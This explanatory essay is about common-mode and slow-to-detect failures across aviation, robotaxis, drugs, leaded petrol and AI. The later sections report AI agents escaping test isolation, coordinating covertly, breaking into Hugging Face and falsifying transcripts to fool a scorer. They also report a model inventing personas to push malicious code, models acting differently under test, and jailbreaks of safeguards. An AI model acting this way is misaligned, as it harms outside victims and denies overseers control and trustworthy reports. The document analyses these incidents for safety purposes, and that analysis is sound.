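On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched nose-down in clear, smooth air. It lost about 100 feet, and the crew diverted to Tampa. NTSB Reports (2025), an unofficial copy of American investigators' records, lists minor injuries to 18 passengers and four flight attendants. The dive lasted four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, according to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French investigators at BEA. They think the dive probably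 began during a switch between two ELACs, flight computers that help control pitch and roll.

Investigators sent the ELACs to their manufacturer in France. According to *Single Event Upset*, from the Belgian space-weather centre SIDC, Airbus meanwhile tested possible causes on a simulator connected to real aircraft parts and ruled out everything except radiation. A high-energy particle can flip a bit in a computer's memory, turning a 0 into a 1. Airbus suspected that the latest ELAC software, version L104, could let the corrupted data affect the flight controls.

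On 28 November Airbus alerted airlines, and European and American regulators issued emergency directives the same day. Airlines had to fix each affected aircraft before its next flight, apart from a few flights without passengers to reach a repair base. The alert covered about 6,000 jets, more than half of the A320 family in service (ARY News, *Airbus issues major A320 recall after flight-control incident*, 2025). Most needed their previous software reinstalled, which took two or three hours. By 1 December fewer than 100 aircraft still needed the repair (Nation Thailand, *Airbus Confirms A320 Fleet Fix Near Completion After Global Safety Scare*, 2025).

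Finding the suspected cause took 29 days, and repairing nearly all the aircraft took three. If each aircraft made about four flights a day, the affected jets made roughly 700,000 flights while Airbus was looking for the fault. The airlines could not have shortened that search by working faster. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimates that the repair required three hours of labour on each of about 550 American aircraft.

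Because the aircraft were alike, one flight with minor injuries was enough to prompt the repair of thousands. Regulators acted before they were certain of the cause. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the European emergency order in July 2026, still describes the ELAC malfunction only as a "possible contributing factor". Regulators moved quickly because, in the worst case the directive describes, a movement of the tail surfaces could overstress the aircraft.

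Thousands of A320s were also exposed to the same solar storm before the software fault was diagnosed. Airbus blamed "intense solar radiation", but SIDC points out that no solar particle storm was under way on 30 October and thinks a cosmic ray, which strikes a single aircraft, more likely. On 11 November, however, a solar eruption raised radiation at cruising altitude to nearly ten times its normal level. This increased the risk for many aircraft at once, though no A320 crashed.

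### Robotaxis that stopped together

On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 driverless taxis belonging to the Chinese technology company Baidu came to a halt in Wuhan. Some stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides, and passengers were afraid to get out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). Police blamed a "system malfunction" and reported no injuries. Baidu had more than 500 vehicles in the city, according to GZH's *Táxis-robôs param na China por aparente 'falha técnica', diz polícia* (2026), so about a fifth of them stopped.

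By late July neither Baidu nor the government had published the cause. An unofficial Chinese account, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), reports that the cars lost contact with Baidu's servers, which triggered a built-in safety response that stopped them where they were. It also mentions several rear-end collisions. If this is right, the safety response turned a lost connection into a common-mode failure. Stopping is often sensible for one car in trouble, but a hundred stopped cars block the roads rescuers need. One passenger phoned customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026).

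Human backup failed in a similar way in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut darkened traffic lights across about a third of the city. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals successfully that day, but so many cars asked for confirmation at once that replies came late and stalled cars added to the congestion, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). A remote team large enough for an ordinary day's requests can be far too small when a blackout leads many of the same cars to ask for help together.

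After the Wuhan stoppage, Baidu's service there closed for about four months. China also stopped issuing new robotaxi permits to any company while it reviewed the industry. The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* reports that Baidu's rivals Pony AI and WeRide kept their existing services running.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Airbus protects the A320 against faults in its elevator and aileron computers (ELACs) partly by adding a second group of flight computers from another manufacturer, with a different processor and separately written software. A hospital could likewise check one company's AI model with another's, but that helps only if the two models make different mistakes.

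In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether independently written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities separately write the same missile-defence program, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI programming agents. They ran 48 programs, written in three languages with models from several companies, on a million inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the failures had been independent.

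Many of the faulty programs contained the same geometrical error. The task required the smallest circle that encloses three points, but these programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. Even so, letting three programs vote cut the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131. Voting helped most against the rare very bad program. But two programs with the same fault can outvote a correct one, and the worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs.

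Language models also share errors when they answer questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared several hundred models on multiple-choice tests. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one set of results, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong options. On another set, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. The more accurate the two models were, the more errors they shared, even when different companies had built them. Replacing weak models with better ones may therefore reduce the number of mistakes while making the remaining ones harder to catch with a second model.

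Random choice is too easy a standard, because some wrong answers are likely choices for people as well as machines. Some shared errors also come from faults in the tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong, and found that in some cases the models agreed because the question was flawed. Comparing models with people is more informative. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) analyzed forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means perfectly matched ones. Correlations among human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3, although that range comes from earlier research on other questions.

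*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models as judges that choose the better of two answers. Judges built on the most capable models had an error correlation of 0.42 when they came from different companies, about the same as the 0.40 between models from Google's Gemini family. The correlation between these judges and open-weight models was only 0.07. If two judges each err at rate $q$ and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the second also errs on a share $q + \rho(1-q)$ of the first one's mistakes. If $q$ is 10%, the second judge would miss 48% of those mistakes at a correlation of 0.42 and 16% at 0.07.

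An open-weight judge that was wrong twice as often, 20% of the time, would still miss only about 28% of the errors. So a weaker model that differs from the one it checks can be the better safety check, although it would also dispute more correct answers.

Polling many models doesn't solve the problem of shared faults. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models voting together answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but voting could not identify which model was right. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that voting among programs written by 12 models improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently.

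### Algorithmic monoculture

Widespread reliance on the same algorithm can do harm even when the algorithm does not fail. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, 2021) analyses two firms that each want to hire the best person from the same pool of applicants. A randomly chosen firm picks first. Each firm can rank the applicants with a shared algorithm or with its own human evaluator. The evaluators are less accurate than the algorithm, but they make different mistakes from each other.

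If both firms use the algorithm, they get the same ranking, and the firm that picks second must take the next name on it. With its own ranking, that firm might have found a good applicant whom the algorithm underrated. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that using the algorithm can be the better choice for each firm whatever the other does, yet leave the two together with worse hires than if both had used humans. Because the algorithm works as intended, neither firm sees a failure to investigate.

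Kim and colleagues simulated a larger market with real CVs. Each of 20 firms ranked the applicants with a randomly chosen language model and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen at random. Some of those applicants were probably unsuitable, and good human recruiters would all have rejected them too. Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg, two of the researchers, have also argued that monoculture can benefit applicants on average, because those the algorithm favours can choose among several offers and about as many people get hired.

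Monoculture also removes evidence of mistakes. A firm can learn that it wrongly rejected someone if that person does well at a competitor, but not if every firm rejects them. Similarly, if all hospitals followed one model's advice on a treatment, none would have results from doing something else.

### Could a hospital do without its model?

The provider of a hosted model can switch it off or go back to an earlier version. Whether it should depends on what users would do instead. When regulators grounded the 737 MAX, airlines cancelled flights and used other aircraft that were at least as safe. A hospital that loses an AI model may have to return work to staff who have grown used to the model's help, or may find that the people who used to do the work have left.

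Suppose a model checks prescriptions and catches 20 dangerous ones per million that staff would miss. It then develops a fault and approves some dangerous prescriptions that staff alone would have stopped. If the hospital has no substitute, withdrawing the model saves patients only once the fault lets through more than 20 per million. If a rival model could catch 18, the hospital should switch once the fault lets through more than two. A good substitute therefore lets a hospital act on a much smaller fault, and probably earlier. Without one, doctors and regulators have reason to wait for stronger evidence while the harm continues.

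The substitute must also be available when the first model isn't. Two medical products from different vendors may run on the same underlying model, so a hospital that bought both would still depend on one model. Rival models can also depend on the same suppliers. On 18 November 2025 a fault at Cloudflare, an American company that carries traffic for many websites, cut many users off from both ChatGPT and Claude. When one large provider goes down, its users may switch to the others at the same time, and those may lack the computing power to serve them.

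The experiments on correlated errors suggest that a different model could share the fault that led to the grounding. Going back to an earlier version of the same model is quicker but helps only if the fault is new. To test a substitute quickly on the cases the first model got wrong, the hospital needs to have kept records of them. While nothing is wrong, it can also switch the model off for a day to see whether its staff can still do the work.

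## What changes when someone is trying to cause the failure?

An attacker looks for the case where a product is weakest, exploits it repeatedly, and switches to another method once someone fixes the fault. Metal fatigue and cosmic rays don't adapt to repairs in this way, so a record of accidents is a poor guide to attacks.

### Ordinary use and deliberate search

Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to one question in a billion. If people ask it a billion ordinary questions a day, it fails about once a day, and its developers may reasonably call it safe. But anyone who finds the bad question can ask it repeatedly and get a dangerous answer nearly every time. Years of ordinary use would not have shown how hard that question was to find.

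Repairs also do less against attackers than against accidents. If a product has ten faults that each cause a tenth of its accidents, repairing nine prevents 90% of the accidents. An attacker needs only one, so attacks can continue through the tenth. The nine repairs still help if the last fault is harder to find, because attackers with less skill or patience will give up.

Identical copies make each victim cheaper to attack. If finding a weakness costs $C$, using it on one victim costs $c$, and $n$ victims share the weakness, the cost per victim is

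$$\frac{C}{n} + c$$

Suppose an expert needs seven hours to find a weakness. If every target is different, the attacker must search for seven hours per victim, but if a million people use the same model, the search takes about a fortieth of a second per victim. The defender can also protect all million users with one repair, but only after learning of the weakness.

### Hijackings before and after passenger screening

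Aviation has a long record of deliberate attacks. Published counts of hijackings differ slightly, so most of these figures are rounded:

| Year | Hijackings of American aircraft, including attempts |
|---|---|
| 1967 | 1 |
| 1968 | about 20 |
| 1969 | about 40 |
| 1970 | about 25 |
| 1971 | about 25 |
| 1972 | about 30 |
| 1973 | 1 or 2 |
| 1980 | about 20 |
| 2001 | 4 |

Hijackings jumped after 1967 as hijackers copied each other. Nothing about the aircraft explains the increase. Most of the early hijackers wanted to go to Cuba. In November 1971 a man known as D. B. Cooper collected a ransom and parachuted out of a Boeing 727, and about fifteen others tried something similar in 1972.

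From January 1973 the FAA required airlines to screen every passenger and search every carry-on bag, and hijackings almost stopped. Screening was probably the main reason, although the United States and Cuba also agreed that February to prosecute hijackers or send them back. Hijackings to Cuba revived in 1980, partly because some hijackers carried weapons that metal detectors could not sense.

By 2001 nobody had hijacked an American airliner for about ten years. Earlier hijackers had mostly wanted transport, money or publicity, so airlines trained their crews to cooperate and land safely. On 11 September, 19 men passed through airport screening, took over four airliners and flew three of them into buildings. Nearly 3,000 people died. Forecasts based on past hijackings would have missed this attack, because there had been none in the previous decade and the hijackers of the 1970s had wanted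 to land.

Defenders adapted too. Passengers on the fourth aircraft learned by phone what had happened to the others and fought back, and it crashed in a field. Airlines then fitted reinforced cockpit doors, which made it much harder for passengers to take over an aircraft. In March 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked his captain out behind such a door and flew into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board.

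### How well do AI safeguards hold?

AI companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters to catch what the training misses. A jailbreak is an attack that gets past these safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works for many requests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, employs experts who try to find jailbreaks before criminals do.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. Experts needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first system, using a weakness that was already public. For the second, they needed a new attack and more than seven hours, about 40 times as much effort. Even so, AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

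Two systems are weak evidence of a trend, and biological misuse is among the best-defended subjects. AISI found jailbreaks for other kinds of request much more easily, and some recent systems failed against simple, publicly available attacks. More capable models were hardly better protected in one public competition, where capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack. Safeguards therefore seem to improve when companies work on them.

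More recent evidence is mixed. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), AISI's team took about six hours to get hacking tips from what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot. Because this test covered hacking rather than biology, it doesn't show that progress has stalled. But in February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. When a program searches for jailbreaks, hours of expert work no longer measure how difficult an attack is.

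In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to try to break into about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic attributed the campaign to Chinese state-sponsored hackers, who had jailbroken the model by misleading it about the purpose of the work, and reported that a few of the intrusions succeeded. It estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in at a handful of decision points. Outside security researchers complained that Anthropic published too little evidence for others to check these claims. If the estimate is right, the number of victims depended much less on human labour than in an ordinary hacking campaign.

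Anthropic spent about ten days tracing the operation, banned the accounts and warned the organizations affected. The provider of a hosted model can do this because the attacker's requests pass through the provider's computers. An open-weight model has no accounts to ban, and users can cheaply remove its trained refusals. AISI found in 2026 that recent open-weight models matched the hacking skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Good safeguards on the best hosted models may therefore delay an attacker by only about four to seven months.

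### The Hugging Face intrusion

An AI system can also search for weaknesses without a human attacker. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to.

OpenAI published a technical report on the incident. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) gave a separate account in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, after working on OpenAI's premises for six days. Two of them work for METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They took no payment from OpenAI, but the company could redact non-public information.

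OpenAI was testing whether its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and had tried to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. Many of the tasks were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other.

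Agents had been getting round their isolation for two months before the intrusion:

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training leave notes for each other in a shared software store, and some reach the internet through it |
| 26 May or thereabouts | An OpenAI team notices the notes and the internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the test, but they advise that it need not stop |
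| 5–6 July | After an outage, OpenAI takes the store offline and closes the weaknesses it has found |
| 7 July | Testing resumes |
| 8 July | Agents find a new way to leave notes |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the intrusion with its agents |

OpenAI's repairs held for about a day after testing resumed. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents then used the new message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Agents shared their discoveries, so login details found by one became available to all. Some knowingly risked their own tasks on experiments that could help the others.

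OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions to their tasks, but Wijk and colleagues think they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it into passing them on impossible tasks. The difference matters for the fix, because hiding the answers more securely wouldn't stop an agent that is trying to deceive the scorer.

Both accounts describe behaviour much like a human attacker's, and training had probably strengthened it. In one training task, an agent exploited a weakness to copy the answer it was supposed to work out, and the training process rewarded it. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs for the model that drove the attack. An undiscovered fault in a training task can make a model better at finding faults, whereas an undiscovered fault in an aircraft has no such effect on the next aircraft.

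Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stresses that OpenAI failed to act on several warnings. A team first noticed the behaviour in late May, and OpenAI took about eight more weeks to recognise what its agents had done. The test conditions also matter, because in OpenAI's preliminary experiments agents were more than 100 times less likely to attack outside systems when they ran with the software and instructions used in its products. OpenAI ran those experiments itself after the incident.

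### Unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs

Two weeks after the intrusion, AISI found similar behaviour in its own tests. It had given seven models a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with access to the real internet and the developers' filters off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) identifies 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their combined 44 runs.

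In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. The agent had been active since 25 July. Staff discovered it on 28 July after a security alert about unusual data transfers, and they stopped every run within an hour.

The 21% rate for Mythos 5 is only a rough guide. The runs weren't independent, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort and later agents reused accounts left by an earlier one. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task look impossible by permitted means, but agents broke the limits in other runs where they had everything they needed. The problem wasn't confined to one institute or company. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists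 cases in which models from Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into outside organizations during cybersecurity tests.

### When a system behaves differently under test

Unlike De Havilland's cabin section, a car can be programmed to detect a test and behave differently. Volkswagen deliberately fitted millions of diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and cut pollution during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. An AI model might learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, and AISI has found a few cases in which models recognised that they were being evaluated and acted differently.

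If 3,000 independent tests produce no failure, the failure rate is probably below one in 1,000, by the same reasoning as for airliners. But if the model recognises nine in ten of those tests and always behaves well in them, only 300 tests provide evidence about its behaviour elsewhere, and the limit rises to one in 100. If it recognises every test, even a million clean results provide no such evidence. Developers don't know what share of tests the model recognises, so they can't correct for it.

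The error can also go the other way, if a model behaves worse because it believes that nobody real is involved. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined this possibility by rebuilding AISI's July exercise as a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026) reports that it attacked just as often after the researchers told it repeatedly that the target was a real person with no part in the test. A mistaken belief that it was in a simulation therefore doesn't seem to explain the behaviour.

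In Anthropic's own replays, which started from one point in the original record, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs and three other models did so in 0–13%, according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models did better because of better training or because they noticed the test. Simulated replays can't easily settle this, because the models may recognize the replay itself as a test.

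Researchers exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating by measuring its cars on the road. OpenAI has moved towards similar testing for AI by replaying real conversations, which should be harder for a model to recognise as tests. Dangerous actions by agents are harder to study this way because a realistic test needs real targets.

### What defenders learn from attacks

Defenders also learn from every attack they notice, and a company that hosts its own models can apply the lesson to all of its records. No airline could search millions of past flights for a newly discovered kind of sabotage. After its models broke into outside systems during tests, Anthropic searched its stored transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the search flagged. Claude found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others that were as bad or worse. The result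 is reassuring but not conclusive, since a Claude model may overlook the same things as the models it reviews.

Logs are useful only if the system can't alter them. Wijk and colleagues examined transcripts from OpenAI's agents and found that the agents had falsified parts of about 7% of them, always on a small scale. The agents seem to have been trying to fool the automatic scorer, and OpenAI found little evidence of attempts to mislead human reviewers.

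OpenAI has since extended automated monitoring of its models' reasoning, and it claims its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face intrusion. AISI now has to justify internet access for each test and is adding monitoring that can block an agent while it runs. These changes make it easier to catch an agent that breaks its limits, but they do not make agents less likely to try. On 28 September, ten weeks after OpenAI traced the intrusion to its agents, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

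## What if harm takes longer to notice than the technology takes to spread?

OpenAI needed about eight weeks to recognise what its agents had been doing, although it had records of their work. Harm from a drug or a chatbot can stay hidden for years because it happens at home, builds up slowly or looks like an illness people already get. Meanwhile the product may gain millions of users. Thalidomide, the painkiller Vioxx and leaded petrol all spread widely before anyone proved how much harm they did, despite early warnings about each.

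### Thalidomide

The German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and West Germans could buy it without a prescription. It also relieved morning sickness, so doctors gave it to pregnant women. The drug reached 46 countries, and advertisements called it completely safe, according to *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis* (Vargesson, 2015). By August 1961 more than a million people were taking it regularly, according to a Der Spiegel article quoted by the World Socialist Web Site (2012).

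The first warning was nerve damage in adults. By early 1959 some patients had tingling or numbness in their feet and hands. Morning Star, a British socialist newspaper, accuses Grünenthal of suppressing reports of the damage. In the United States, Frances Kelsey, who reviewed new drugs for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), took the nerve damage seriously, worried about the effect on pregnancy and refused to approve thalidomide. Time's *Thalidomide on Trial* puts the number of American victims below 20.

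The first babies affected by thalidomide were born in mid-1958, according to the German weekly Jungle World. Many had phocomelia, in which the hands or feet grow close to the body because the long bones of the limb are short or missing. Doctors suspected genes, pollution and nuclear tests. In November 1961 the Hamburg paediatrician Widukind Lenz identified the drug as the cause, as William McBride did independently in Australia. Grünenthal withdrew it that month. Detection took about 40 months from the first affected births, and over 10,000 children had severe birth defects. Nobody knows how many pregnant women took the drug.

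The link between thalidomide and birth defects was hard to detect for several reasons. The drug damaged the embryo only between about the 20th and 36th day after conception, so many women who took it at other times had healthy babies. The damage became visible only at birth, about eight months later. Mice, the usual test animals, are less sensitive to the drug than people are. West Germany had no effective drug law, and complaints went mostly to the company that sold the drug.

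Lenz had a great advantage because phocomelia had been one of the rarest birth defects. The cases he graphed followed thalidomide's sales curve with an eight-month lag. Even so, lawyers for Grünenthal's executives argued at their 1968 trial that statistics can't prove a cause. If thalidomide had slightly increased a common defect instead, Lenz might not have noticed anything to investigate.

### Vioxx

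Vioxx caused a common illness. The American company Merck launched it in May 1999 as a painkiller gentler on the stomach than older drugs. By September 2004, more than 80 million people worldwide had taken it. Doctors in the United States wrote more than 84 million prescriptions for it, according to the Los Angeles Times (2004).

The FDA's *Vioxx (rofecoxib) Questions and Answers* gives the main dates. About 5,000 patients took Vioxx in trials before its approval, and they showed no increase in heart attacks. In 2000, a larger trial found more heart attacks among patients taking Vioxx than among those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. This was the first strong warning, but it could have meant either that Vioxx harmed the heart or that naproxen protected it. Merck favoured the second explanation. The FDA added the result to the drug's label in 2002, and sales continued.

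The proof came from a trial that Merck designed to test whether Vioxx prevented growths in the bowel. Its 2,600 patients took either Vioxx or a placebo, so a comparison drug that protected the heart could not explain any difference between the groups. Heart attacks and strokes were nearly twice as common with Vioxx, and the difference emerged after 18 months. Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004. *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death* (2005), a study of Californian patients, then found no sign that naproxen protects the heart.

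*Rofecoxib caused excess heart disease* (Mayor, 2005) reports an estimate of 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) suggests that there might have been 1.3 million extra heart attacks and strokes worldwide. That is probably too high, because it applies the risk found in the bowel trial to all 80 million users, many of whom took the drug for much less time than the trial's patients.

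When a patient taking Vioxx had a heart attack, doctors had little reason to suspect the drug. Many people who took it for arthritis were in their seventies, when heart attacks are common anyway. Most countries relied on doctors and patients to report suspected side effects, and people report fewer than one in ten of the serious ones. They are least likely to report an illness that already has an obvious explanation.

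Merck also held evidence that outsiders couldn't see. Joseph Ross and his colleagues obtained the company's trial data through lawsuits and found that 36% of the patients in placebo trials before the bowel study were in unpublished trials. They concluded that a combined analysis would have shown the risk in 2001, three years before the withdrawal, according to MDedge's *Was Rofecoxib CV Risk Evident in 2001?* Merck rejected their methods, and all of the researchers had worked as consultants for people suing the company.

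Medical records can get around both problems. Moslemzadeh and colleagues used British family doctors' records to study patients who had a heart attack, a stroke or heart failure. They compared each patient's use of Vioxx in the three months before the event with their own use in earlier periods, which removes differences between people such as sex or long-term health. Vioxx prescriptions were more common just before the event, and the pattern was statistically clear with only two years of data. But the researchers knew which drug and which illnesses to examine. Someone checking every drug against every illness in 2001 would also have faced many false alarms.

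### Leaded petrol

In the early 1920s American companies began adding a lead compound to petrol to make engines run smoothly. Workers at a New Jersey refinery soon suffered convulsions, and five died. In April 1925 the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be "in nearly universal use before the public and the government awakens to the situation" (quoted in Mielke 2018, *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*). By 1936, 90% of American petrol contained the additive, according to The Nation's timeline *8,5000 Years of LEAD…*.

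Convincing evidence that small amounts of lead harm children came only in 1979, 54 years after Henderson's speech, when Herbert Needleman measured the lead in schoolchildren's baby teeth and found that those with more lead did worse in class. By then nearly every American had been breathing lead for decades. According to *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century*, a national survey from 1976 to 1980 found more than 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood in 99.8% of young children. American health authorities now regard 3.5 as high. According to an estimate cited in *Childhood Lead‐Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At‐Risk Housing Nationwide*, leaded petrol lowered the combined IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by about 824 million points. That is an average of two or three points each, which is too little for a parent or teacher to notice in one child.

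Scientists could not measure such small quantities of lead before the 1940s. Independent research was also scarce, and the European Environment Agency describes industry as the main source of information for several decades. Robert Kehoe, whose work the lead industry funded, insisted from 1925 on that critics produce hard evidence of harm before anyone restricted the product, so the lack of research favoured the product. Nriagu (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe’s Paradigm of ‘‘Show Me the Data’’*, calls the resulting system voluntary self-regulation by the industry.

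Needleman had no lead-free children to study, so he compared children with higher and lower doses. Removing lead from petrol later provided a better comparison. The United States began phasing out leaded petrol in 1975, partly because it ruined the catalytic converters on new cars. The share of young children with more than 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood fell from nearly 80% in the late 1970s to under 5% in the early 1990s (Angrand, Collins and colleagues, 2022, *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*). Algeria became the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars in 2021.

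### How exposure grows during the delay

If a product has $N_0$ users when it first does harm, and the number doubles every $T$ months, then after a detection delay of $L$ months it has

$$N = N_0 \times 2^{L/T}$$

users. The doubling time has been about nine and a half months for ChatGPT's weekly users and was about nine and a half years for early American driving. The table shows how many times larger use would become during delays of different lengths.

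| Detection delay | Growth at ChatGPT's pace | Growth at the pace of early American driving |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 times | 1.01 times |
| 1 year | 2.4 times | 1.1 times |
| 40 months (thalidomide) | 19 times | 1.3 times |
| 64 months (Vioxx, from launch to withdrawal) | 107 times | 1.5 times |

If a product spread at ChatGPT's pace, recognising a harm nine and a half months earlier would halve the number of people using it at the time of recognition. With early cars, the same head start would have meant about 6% less driving at that point.

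The difference in total harm is smaller than these figures suggest, because technologies that spread slowly also do harm throughout the delay. For every million people using a product when it first does harm, a 40-month delay adds up to about 240 million months of use at ChatGPT's pace and 45 million at the pace of early driving, which is about five times as much rather than fourteen.

ChatGPT's growth has already slowed, so the formula describes the past better than the future. If a harm began in November 2023 and nobody recognised it until September 2026, the number of weekly users exposed to it would have grown twelvefold.

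The formula also treats the delay as fixed, but mass use can shorten it when the harm is a rare, distinctive illness like phocomelia. Mass use helps less when the harm is a small rise in a common illness, because the number of users who would have fallen ill anyway grows too. If nearly everyone uses the product, researchers have few non-users to compare them with.

### Social media and teenagers

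Researchers have argued for about a decade over whether social media harms teenagers' mental health. In the CDC's survey of American high-school students, the share of girls who reported persistent sadness or hopelessness rose from 36% in 2011 to 47% in 2019. Smartphones and apps such as Instagram spread among teenagers in the same years. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that they caused much of the rise by taking time away from sleep and friends and by encouraging girls in particular to compare themselves with others.

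Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski (2019) examined surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that use of digital technology explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being. In 2023 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that the research did not support the claim that social media changes adolescent health across the population. Haidt and his allies reply that broad measures of screen time hide the effect, because they mix television with social media and boys with girls. They find stronger links for girls who use social media heavily, though unhappiness could also lead girls to spend more time online.

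Both sides mostly compare teenagers who use social media more with those who use it less. About 95% of American teenagers use it, and the few who don't may differ in other ways, such as having stricter parents. Suppose social media raises the share of depressed teenagers in a school from 10% to 15% by moving friendships online, which isolates non-users as much as it hurts users. A survey would find that 15% of both groups were depressed, and so no link between social media use and depression. An experiment that paid some students to quit for a month might even find that they felt worse, because their friends were still online.

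The early spread of Facebook gives a better comparison, because the site opened to one group of American colleges after another between 2004 and 2006. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin (2022) compared health survey answers from students at colleges that already had it and colleges still waiting for it. Students' mental health worsened when Facebook arrived, by about a fifth as much as people's typically does when they lose a job. This is some of the strongest evidence of harm, because the students didn't choose when their college joined. But the study covers college students using a simple website on computers, and the effect of today's apps on a 13-year-old could be larger or smaller.

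Facebook became available in stages because of how the small company happened to grow, whereas ChatGPT was available to almost anyone with an internet connection on its first day. Researchers therefore have fewer natural comparisons between people with and without access to ChatGPT, although Italy's temporary ban in 2023 provided a brief one.

### Slow harms from chatbots

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that about 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations, 0.15% explicitly indicated suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so these shares represent about 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people, though the groups overlap. OpenAI warns that such rare conversations are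 difficult to count and that small changes in method could alter the figures considerably.

These figures don't show that ChatGPT caused any of the distress. About one in twenty American adults seriously considers suicide in a given year, so any product with 800 million users will have many suicidal people among them. To estimate ChatGPT's effect, researchers would need to know how often similar people become suicidal without it.

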